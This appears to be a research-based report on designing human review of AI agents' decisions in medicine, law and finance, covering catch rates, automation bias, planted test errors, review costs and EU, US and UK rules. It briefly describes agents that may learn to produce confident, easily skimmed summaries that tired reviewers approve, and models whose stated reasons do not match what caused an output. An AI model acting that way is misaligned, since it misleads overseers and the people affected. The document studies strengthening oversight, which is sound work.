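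### Applying both to the three cases

The organisation should first apply the rules, in software that the agent can't change, and then apply a confidence cut-off to the remaining cases. It has to set the cut-off using only these cases, because the rules remove the riskiest ones and so change the mix of cases.

| | Always defer | Decide alone if confidence is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Drugs that the kidneys clear; any dose that differs from the current record; any renewal after a hospital stay | Renewals of low-risk drugs at an unchanged dose |
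| Law firm | Entering, moving or deleting a deadline; acting on a client's instruction that predates the last major event in the case | Sorting incoming documents; adding an extra, earlier reminder |
| Company | Changed bank details; amounts over the limit; invoices that don't match an order | Payments to a supplier's usual account under the limit |

Suppose the clinic handles 50,000 renewals a year. The rules send 10,000 to doctors because of the drug and another 4,000 because of a mismatch or a hospital stay. If 80% of the remaining 36,000 pass the cut-off, the agent decides 28,800 alone, a coverage of 58%, and doctors handle the other 21,200. Heart drugs could move into the automatic group later, but only after the agent has made no errors on about 3,000 renewals it would have decided alone.

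The law firm gains least because it can't demonstrate the error rate below 0.01% that deadlines require, and the legal study gives it little reason to trust a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. It can still divide the work by the harm each action can do. The agent may add an extra reminder without asking, since one that comes too early wastes a few minutes, but a lawyer has to approve any change that would move a date later or remove it.

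## How much error human review removes, and how to arrange it

A doctor who handles a deferred renewal can decide it from scratch or check one the agent has prepared. Checking is quicker, but its safety depends on the catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. If the agent's error rate is e and the catch rate is c, the error rate after review, or residual error, is e × (1 − c). With an error rate of 30% and a catch rate of 70%, 9% of the renewals are still wrong.

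To bring the residual error down to a threshold t, the reviewer needs a catch rate of 1 − t/e. For the clinic's heart-drug threshold of 0.1%:

| Agent's error rate | Residual error at a 70% catch rate | Catch rate needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 3% | 99% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 0.06% | 50% |

Human review can bring an agent's error rate down to a tolerable level far more easily when the rate is already close to that level. To keep the final error rate at 0.1%, a doctor could miss only one in 300 of the errors made by an agent that is wrong 30% of the time, but could miss half of those made by an agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time.

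Reviewers also make some correct outputs wrong. If the agent's error rate is e, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors but spoil a share s of its correct outputs, the residual error is e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s. Suppose an agent is wrong on 2% of prescription renewals and the doctor reviewing them catches 95% of its errors. If the doctor also turns one correct renewal in 1,000 into a wrong one, the residual error rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. A more accurate agent leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

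### Measured catch rates

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

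*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o (size unpublished). For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

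In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They then saw answers, with citations, from CORA, a system running on the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant the errors in CORA's answers.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visit records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians during live care. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 of these visits, and 67 of those harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes.

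| Reviewers | Wrong outputs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Planted mammogram ratings | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Planted mammogram ratings | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Planted mammogram ratings | 46% |
| Dermatology doctors | CORA's wrong answers | 34% |
| Kenyan clinicians in live care | Harmful recommendations | 42% |
| Doctors in Pakistan | Planted diagnoses | about 62% |

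"Caught" means the final answer was right or, in Kenya, the harmful advice did not appear in the notes. The figure for Pakistan is an estimate. Doctors who received planted errors diagnosed 76.1% of cases correctly, against 90.5% for the others. If they did as well as the others on their three clean cases, they were right in about 62% of the flawed ones. Some of them never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

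No group reached 70%. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and the very experienced radiologists would have reduced the error rate only to about 16%.

Checking a renewal is easier than making a diagnosis, so these figures may be too pessimistic for the clinic. The radiologists rated only about 80% of mammograms correctly even when the suggestion was right, whereas a reviewer can check a dose directly against the current record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A clinic can make verification easy, but it shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch 95% of errors until it has measured how many they catch.

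Experience helps reviewers resist automation bias. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the more senior trainees had far lower odds of it (odds ratio 0.09; *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). The sample was small, though, and even the very experienced radiologists in the earlier experiment missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

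### When review adds errors

Chanda and colleagues' main result is that CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Someone deciding whether to have a doctor review an agent's decisions needs to compare the doctors using CORA with CORA alone, which their counts make possible. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When it was wrong, the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases. When it was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644, mostly by sticking to their own mistake. The error rate was therefore 12.5% for CORA alone and 17.4% when the doctors made the final decision.

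*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an older trial, shows a similar pattern. Some doctors had access to GPT-4 (size unpublished), while others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

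Both experiments used written questions containing all the facts. Models do best on such questions, and a doctor has no information to add. In a clinic, the doctor can open the current record or ask the patient what they are taking. A reviewer with information the agent lacked can catch errors the agent couldn't have avoided, but rereading the same notes may produce no better result than the agent's. Likewise, a manager at the company can find out whether an e-mail about new bank details is forged by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, whereas rereading the e-mail provides only what the agent already had.

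### The errors that survive review

The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a different one. The doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. But a stale memory resembles an error with a convincing citation, because its source is genuine.

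A single catch rate can therefore mislead. Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of renewals, and half of its errors look unsupported while the other half have a plausible source. If the clinic's doctors catch 92% of the unsupported errors and 35% of the plausible ones, the residual error is 0.73%. If the developers then eliminate every unsupported error, the agent's error rate halves to 1%, but the residual error falls only to 0.65%, because the doctors were already catching most of the unsupported errors. At a catch rate of 35%, review would bring the residual error down to 0.1% only if the agent were wrong in no more than 0.15% of cases.

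Explanations haven't stopped biased AI recommendations from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which such recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

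### Lawyers and finance staff

Most of the evidence on lawyers is about whether they check AI output at all. Of 380 Indian law students surveyed by John and colleagues, 52.6% said they only sometimes cross-checked it. Most (81.6%) knew that submitting an invented case could put them in contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

These are self-reports, so they don't give a catch rate, but how often people check limits how high the catch rate can be. A lawyer who checks half of the agent's citations and spots 90% of the false ones among them has a catch rate of 45%.

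Students who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. John and colleagues suggest that people start checking after a bad experience. Another possible explanation is that careful students find more fakes. If the first explanation is right, users will review a very accurate agent least carefully, because they have rarely seen it fail.

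The closest evidence for finance staff comes from clerical data entry, where typing data twice roughly halves the errors, according to pooled figures. This is a useful guide for copying an account number from an invoice, but it is little help in predicting whether a manager would notice a fraud.

### Whether reviewing wears reviewers down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that catch rates will fall over time. When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, its user stops reading what they approve. The agent also takes more steps than anyone can follow. People who rarely have to intervene lose track of the situation and get out of practice at the underlying work, so they are least prepared when a serious error occurs. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also describe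 a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later agents produce more of them.

The trials support only part of this. They show that people accept wrong outputs within a single session, before long use could have eroded anyone's skill. For the decline over months, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on programmers' accounts of their own boredom, studies of other kinds of automation, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of that measures whether a reviewer catches fewer of an agent's errors in the sixth month than in the first, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

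They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent proposes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This seems right for an agent that does something different every day. But renewals are repetitive, so a doctor could learn one agent's typical mistakes, at least until an update changes them.

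A clinic can measure its reviewers' catch rate every month, so it doesn't have to settle the question in advance. If the rate falls, the clinic can move reviewers between tasks or have them do some renewals without the agent, both of which Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### Having the AI check the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a language model checks the clinicians' work for mistakes, rather than the reverse. The clinicians, most of whom have a three-year qualification, examine the patient and decide. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, the model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, or red for a safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge a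 red alert but can then ignore it.

The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians got the tool. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

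These figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. That is a real improvement, but most of the errors remained. The raters also agreed only weakly about which visits contained errors, and OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

Software that checks people's work can fail because it misses an error or because the person ignores its warning. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the comparison group, whose alerts the system recorded but didn't show. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individuals, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians with the tool made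 4% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group in the first month and 13% fewer afterwards.

Many clinicians still rejected good advice in a later randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged most of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but chance could explain the difference.

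A plan can still be unsafe when the last alert is green. Korom and colleagues' raters found a treatment error in 34% of the visits that ended with a green alert, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one.

Penda's clinicians got better at avoiding alerts. The share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks, while the comparison group's stayed between 45% and 50%. This is the opposite of what Mitchell and colleagues predict, perhaps because these clinicians still did the work themselves and the tool corrected them. A doctor who only approves an agent's renewals doesn't get that practice. But the clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse towards the end.

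If doctors prescribe the clinic's heart drugs and software checks the prescriptions, the error rate starts low. British general practitioners make a serious error in 0.18% of prescription items. Software would have to remove 44% of these errors to reach 0.1%, whereas a doctor reviewing an agent with a 2% error rate would have to remove 95%. Penda's 13% reduction would only bring the rate down to about 0.16%, but a narrow check of the dose against the latest kidney result might do better than general advice. The arrangement doesn't save doctors any time, so it suits decisions where safety matters more than speed. The model cost Penda only 4 cents per patient.

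### Review in name only

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna covers for that diagnosis. A doctor then signed the denials for mismatched requests in batches, without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care.

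The arrangement would work the same way if the software were a language model. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Nobody can compare a claim with a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have caught almost none of the software's errors. Their review would have left the error rate nearly unchanged, even though the signature made each denial look like a doctor's decision.

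The clinic could end up with the same arrangement unintentionally if it expects a doctor to approve 400 renewals in an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a doctor could leave a renewal open for a minute without reading it.

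Reviewers who rarely make changes may still be checking carefully, because a very accurate agent needs few corrections. In the Kenyan records, clinicians left their notes unchanged after the model's advice in 62% of visits, but much of that advice may not have called for any change. The best evidence that reviewers are really checking is that they catch planted errors.

The reviewer also needs to be free to reject an output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from approving it, and that employers drop volume targets. For example, an insurer's doctor who upholds a denial saves the employer money, but the patient suffers if the denial is wrong.

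### Design choices and the evidence for them

**Judging before seeing the output.** If reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the agent's, the agent can't influence that first answer. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, but still gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped. A stricter version would send every disagreement to another person instead of letting the doctor switch. At least 219 of the study's 736 decisions (30%) would have needed this second review.

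If reviewers decide every case before seeing the agent's answer, the work takes as long as it would without an agent. For prescription renewals, a clinic could instead ask the doctor to enter only the dose from the current record before the software shows the agent's dose. If the agent has used an outdated dose, the two will differ.

**Showing the source and date of each remembered fact.** The citation results are another reason to show the latest record beside the agent's value, as well as the source of the agent's note. The screen should date both and highlight any difference. None of the trials above tested dates, so the reason for including them comes from how stale memory works. There is some evidence that showing an agent's steps helps reviewers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors less often trusted a wrong output or distrusted a correct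 one when reviewing an agent that showed its use of tools than when reviewing a model that only reasoned.

**Planting errors.** The clinic can mix a few deliberately wrong renewals into the queue and count how many the doctor catches. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors. The rule of three applies here too. If a doctor catches all 60 planted errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the doctor's miss rate is no more than about 5%. If the doctor misses one, the clinic would need about 95 planted errors to support the same conclusion.

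The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. For example, last year's dose with last year's letter attached would test whether the doctor notices when the agent uses outdated information. A dose a hundred times too high would only test whether the doctor is paying attention. Planted errors also have to be rare, or the doctor will search harder than usual. Software must block any that the doctor approves before they reach the pharmacy.

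*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people skip independent checks more often when under mental load. This supports limiting doctors' review caseload but doesn't show what the limit should be. The clinic can find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its doctors catch in the first and last hours of a shift. False alarms also use up attention. When Penda's developers set the threshold for red alerts too low, they found that clinicians might start to ignore the alerts.

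**Adding a second reviewer.** If two doctors each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%, cutting a 2% agent error rate to 0.18%. A third would cut it to 0.05%. But reviewers tend to miss the same plausible errors. If a fifth of the agent's errors look perfect to any reader, adding reviewers can't bring the rate below 0.4%. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source, such as the pharmacy's dispensing history, and shouldn't see whether the first one approved.

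**Approving what enters memory.** A wrong dose in the agent's memory can make every later renewal wrong, so it is efficient to check each dose once, when it is entered. Suppose 2,500 patients renew a heart drug four times a year and one in five has a dose change each year. Checking 500 changes at three minutes each takes 25 hours a year, while reviewing 10,000 renewals at one minute each takes 167. However, an approver who sees only the notes the agent proposes can't notice missing ones. If the agent misses half of the changes, the approver never sees 250 of them. To catch those, a member of staff has to start from the incoming hospital letters and check that each one produced the right note.

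Approval also doesn't replace the later check, because an approved note can go out of date, and an approver's mistake carries over into all of that patient's renewals.

### What a review shift costs

The clinic valued the time saved on a renewal at $10, which is three minutes for a doctor who costs $200 an hour. If the doctor needs half a minute to look up each of the five facts behind a renewal, and another half minute to read and sign it, the review also takes three minutes and the agent saves no time.

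The limit on checking time is lower still when the agent is often wrong, because the doctor has to redo every renewal they reject. If a renewal takes w minutes to do and the doctor rejects a share d, a check saves time only if it takes less than w × (1 − d) minutes. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the doctor catches 70% of its errors, d is 21%, so checking a renewal that takes 3 minutes to do has to take less than 2 minutes 22 seconds.

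Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would need to write the replies themselves. The researchers used 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* cites, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

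A quicker check costs less but presumably catches fewer errors. In the next table, the average cost of a heart-drug renewal is the cost of the doctor's time plus the error rate remaining after review multiplied by $10,000 of harm per error. The catch rates are assumptions, and the table excludes the time needed to correct errors. The last row uses the British rate of serious errors.

| Review | Assumed catch rate | Cost if the agent is wrong in 2% | Cost if the agent is wrong in 0.2% |
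|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $200 | $20 |
| 15 seconds | 40% | $121 | $13 |
| 1 minute | 70% | $63 | $9 |
| 3 minutes | 95% | $20 | $11 |
| Doctor decides without the agent | – | $28 | $28 |

With the more accurate agent, a one-minute check is the cheapest option, and its residual error of 0.06% is within the clinic's threshold. With the less accurate agent, quick checks save time but cost far more than having the doctor do the work. Only the three-minute check is worth having, and it just brings residual error down to 0.1%. It makes renewals safer but doesn't save the doctor any time.

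A one-minute check is realistic only if the software finds the five current values for the doctor. The clinic sends doctors 21,200 renewals a year, or about 85 per working day. Doing these from scratch would take just over four hours a day, while checking them at one minute each would take about an hour and a half. If the agent were wrong in 0.2% of them, the doctor would see a real error about once every six working days. Planting two errors a day would add two minutes of checking and give the clinic 60 tests of how often errors are caught in six weeks.

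## What law and professional rules require of the human reviewer

If a doctor approves a prescription renewal after a minute's review and the dose is wrong, the doctor, the clinic or the software company may be held responsible, depending on the country and the field. None of the rules below sets a tolerable error rate or the share of errors a reviewer must catch. Most require that a qualified person be able to check the output, or that someone sign to confirm that they checked it.

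### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act's duties on accuracy and human review cover only "high-risk" systems and do not yet apply. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because the technical standards and national assessment bodies were behind schedule.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 |
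| Accuracy, human oversight and deployers' duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Of these, only the literacy duty applies as of December 2026, and a change in force since 27 July 2026 has weakened it. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

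The high-risk rules do not apply to a private organisation's system already in use on the starting date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore launch a credit agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. But agents change often, and replacing the underlying model may well count as a significant change, so the bank might have to stop upgrading its agent to keep the exemption.

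The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes judging people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and emergency triage. It also includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not tools that help lawyers. So it covers neither the law firm's agent nor the company's payments agent. The clinic's agent would be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

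According to *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary of European Commission guidelines by the Irish law firm William Fry, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. If a finance agent that pays suppliers also scored individual customers for credit, its payments work would fall under the high-risk rules too.

An organisation that builds its own agent from a downloaded small model has more duties under the Act than one that buys a product. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a credit agent and puts it into service under its own name is both. As provider, it must manage risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.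 If a customer turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, that company must normally share documentation and known failure modes. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that the system should not be converted to high-risk use.

### What the Act will require of reviewers and their employers

*Article 15* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, sets no accuracy figure, but it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the technical documentation must justify those metrics and give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. A buyer can then test the declared figure on its own cases.

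Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, a standard that is hard to meet for an agent whose accuracy drops as its memory fills. Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later decisions. An agent that writes notes and later acts on them resembles such a system, though a court may not count note-taking as learning.

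The rule on human oversight, *Article 14* in the European Commission's text, is mostly about design. The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
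- stop the system safely.

The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It allows a single reviewer for decisions about loans or drug doses.

*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. The support requirement is the closest the Act comes to limiting a reviewer's caseload. A clinic that allows nine seconds per renewal would struggle to argue that it met this requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. Financial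 institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but this may be too short for an agent that keeps notes for longer. If the agent misreads a letter in January and saves the error in a note, the log that would explain the error may be gone when the patient renews the prescription the following January. The clinic should keep the record of how the agent made each note for as long as the agent can use that note, if data protection law permits.

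*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for putting the duty to enable awareness of automation bias mainly on providers, although the design of the work and its setting also cause the bias. The paper also argues that such a duty may be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial missed more than a third of the planted errors.

### Decisions that software takes alone

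European data protection law already applies to all of these agents when they handle personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU's Court of Justice quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

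Even where an exception allows a fully automated decision, an organisation may not base it on health data without suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Refusing a heart drug surely affects a patient significantly. A European clinic whose agent can refuse renewals on its own would therefore need each patient's explicit consent, unless a national law allows such refusals, so sending every refusal to a doctor would be simpler.

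The court case arose when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders make the decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that a lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't have those details.

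The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if lenders give it a determining role (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The court relied on a German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The ruling was about a score that one company sends to another, but if an organisation's staff approve whatever the agent recommends, a court might likewise treat the recommendation as the decision and the approval as a formality. The organisation's best defence would be records showing that reviewers catch planted errors and have the time and authority to reject an output.

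Article 5 of the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the organisation must be able to demonstrate this. If the agent's memory still lists a superseded dose as current, that could therefore be a breach even if the doctor catches every error it causes. The same article forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than their purpose requires. The clinic can still keep its closed notes of old doses, but it needs a stated reason and a deletion date.

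These rules may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a position on amending data protection law. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations were still to come. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an earlier compromise draft that dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. Organisations have to follow the existing text until a final law takes effect.

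### Medicine

In the United States, much depends on whether the clinic's software counts as a medical device. Congress created an exemption from device regulation in 2016 for software that meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. One criterion is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three.

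1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to satisfy the last criterion, the software or its labelling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language explanation of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The FDA will also consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. An agent that proposes a digoxin renewal and shows the current dose and kidney result has a reasonable case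 for exemption, but one that sends renewals to the pharmacy on its own doesn't, because no professional receives a recommendation.

The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a product can qualify even if busy doctors never open the evidence it shows. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting the criteria is exempt from regulation as a medical device, so the FDA does not check its accuracy before doctors use it. Patient safety then depends mostly on the doctor's review, but the dermatology doctors who could read CORA's citations corrected only about a third of its wrong answers. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since federal review of every dosing aid would be slow and expensive, but a clinic shouldn't treat exemption as evidence that the product is safe.

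The exemption doesn't protect the doctor from malpractice liability either. American malpractice cases usually depend on whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would have in the same circumstances. A clinic is also generally liable for its employees' negligence, and a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

California has a stricter rule for insurers. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors did, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The act sets no minimum review time, but an auditor can check whether the reviewer considered what it requires.

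In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some common prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The permission covers only that scheme, so other clinics can't rely on it. This shows that an agent acting alone needs specific legal authority, even in a state that is keen to allow it.

### Law

American lawyers answer for anything they file, whoever or whatever drafted it. In 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model conduct rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to Williams, its main requirements are that lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may draw on other people's expertise. The opinion is advisory, but New York's guidance incorporates it.

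The opinion allows less checking where earlier testing gives a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on" the tool's results. Few professional rules connect the amount of review to measured accuracy in this way. A firm that has tested its agent on several thousand documents could use the results to justify only spot-checking how the agent sorts incoming post. According to New York State Bar Association guidance, independent benchmarks aren't available, so for now most firms would have to produce this evidence themselves.

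Part 161 of New York's court rules, in force since 1 June 2026, contains a model rule on court filings made with AI that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who files such a document must review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material, which in effect sets the tolerable rate for fabricated citations at zero. The filer's signature certifies the review, and a false certification can bring sanctions.

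The rule also binds people without a lawyer, who sign the same certificate as a lawyer with a legal research subscription. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share with text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Many of these litigants use AI because they can't afford other help. Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of what it writes.

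Courts have punished false citations since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Williams cites a database of over 2,293 incidents, although the paper's summary gives more than 1,500 cases. How often lawyers make this mistake is unknown, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Williams also cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, so incidents could increase even if each user became more careful.

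England's High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by the client, who had used AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, even if someone else did it, and referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator. It warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent such errors, and warned that judges would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

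### Finance

American lending law doesn't require a human to review a loan decision, so an agent can refuse a loan alone, provided that the reasons given are specific and true. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

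A language model's written explanation may not match what caused its output. If an outdated note about an old debt led to a refusal but the letter cited low income, the lender would have given a false reason, and the applicant would have lost the chance to correct the record. A lender can reduce this risk by using the agent only to collect and record values, then applying fixed rules to them to make the decision. A reviewer can then check the stated reasons against the record.

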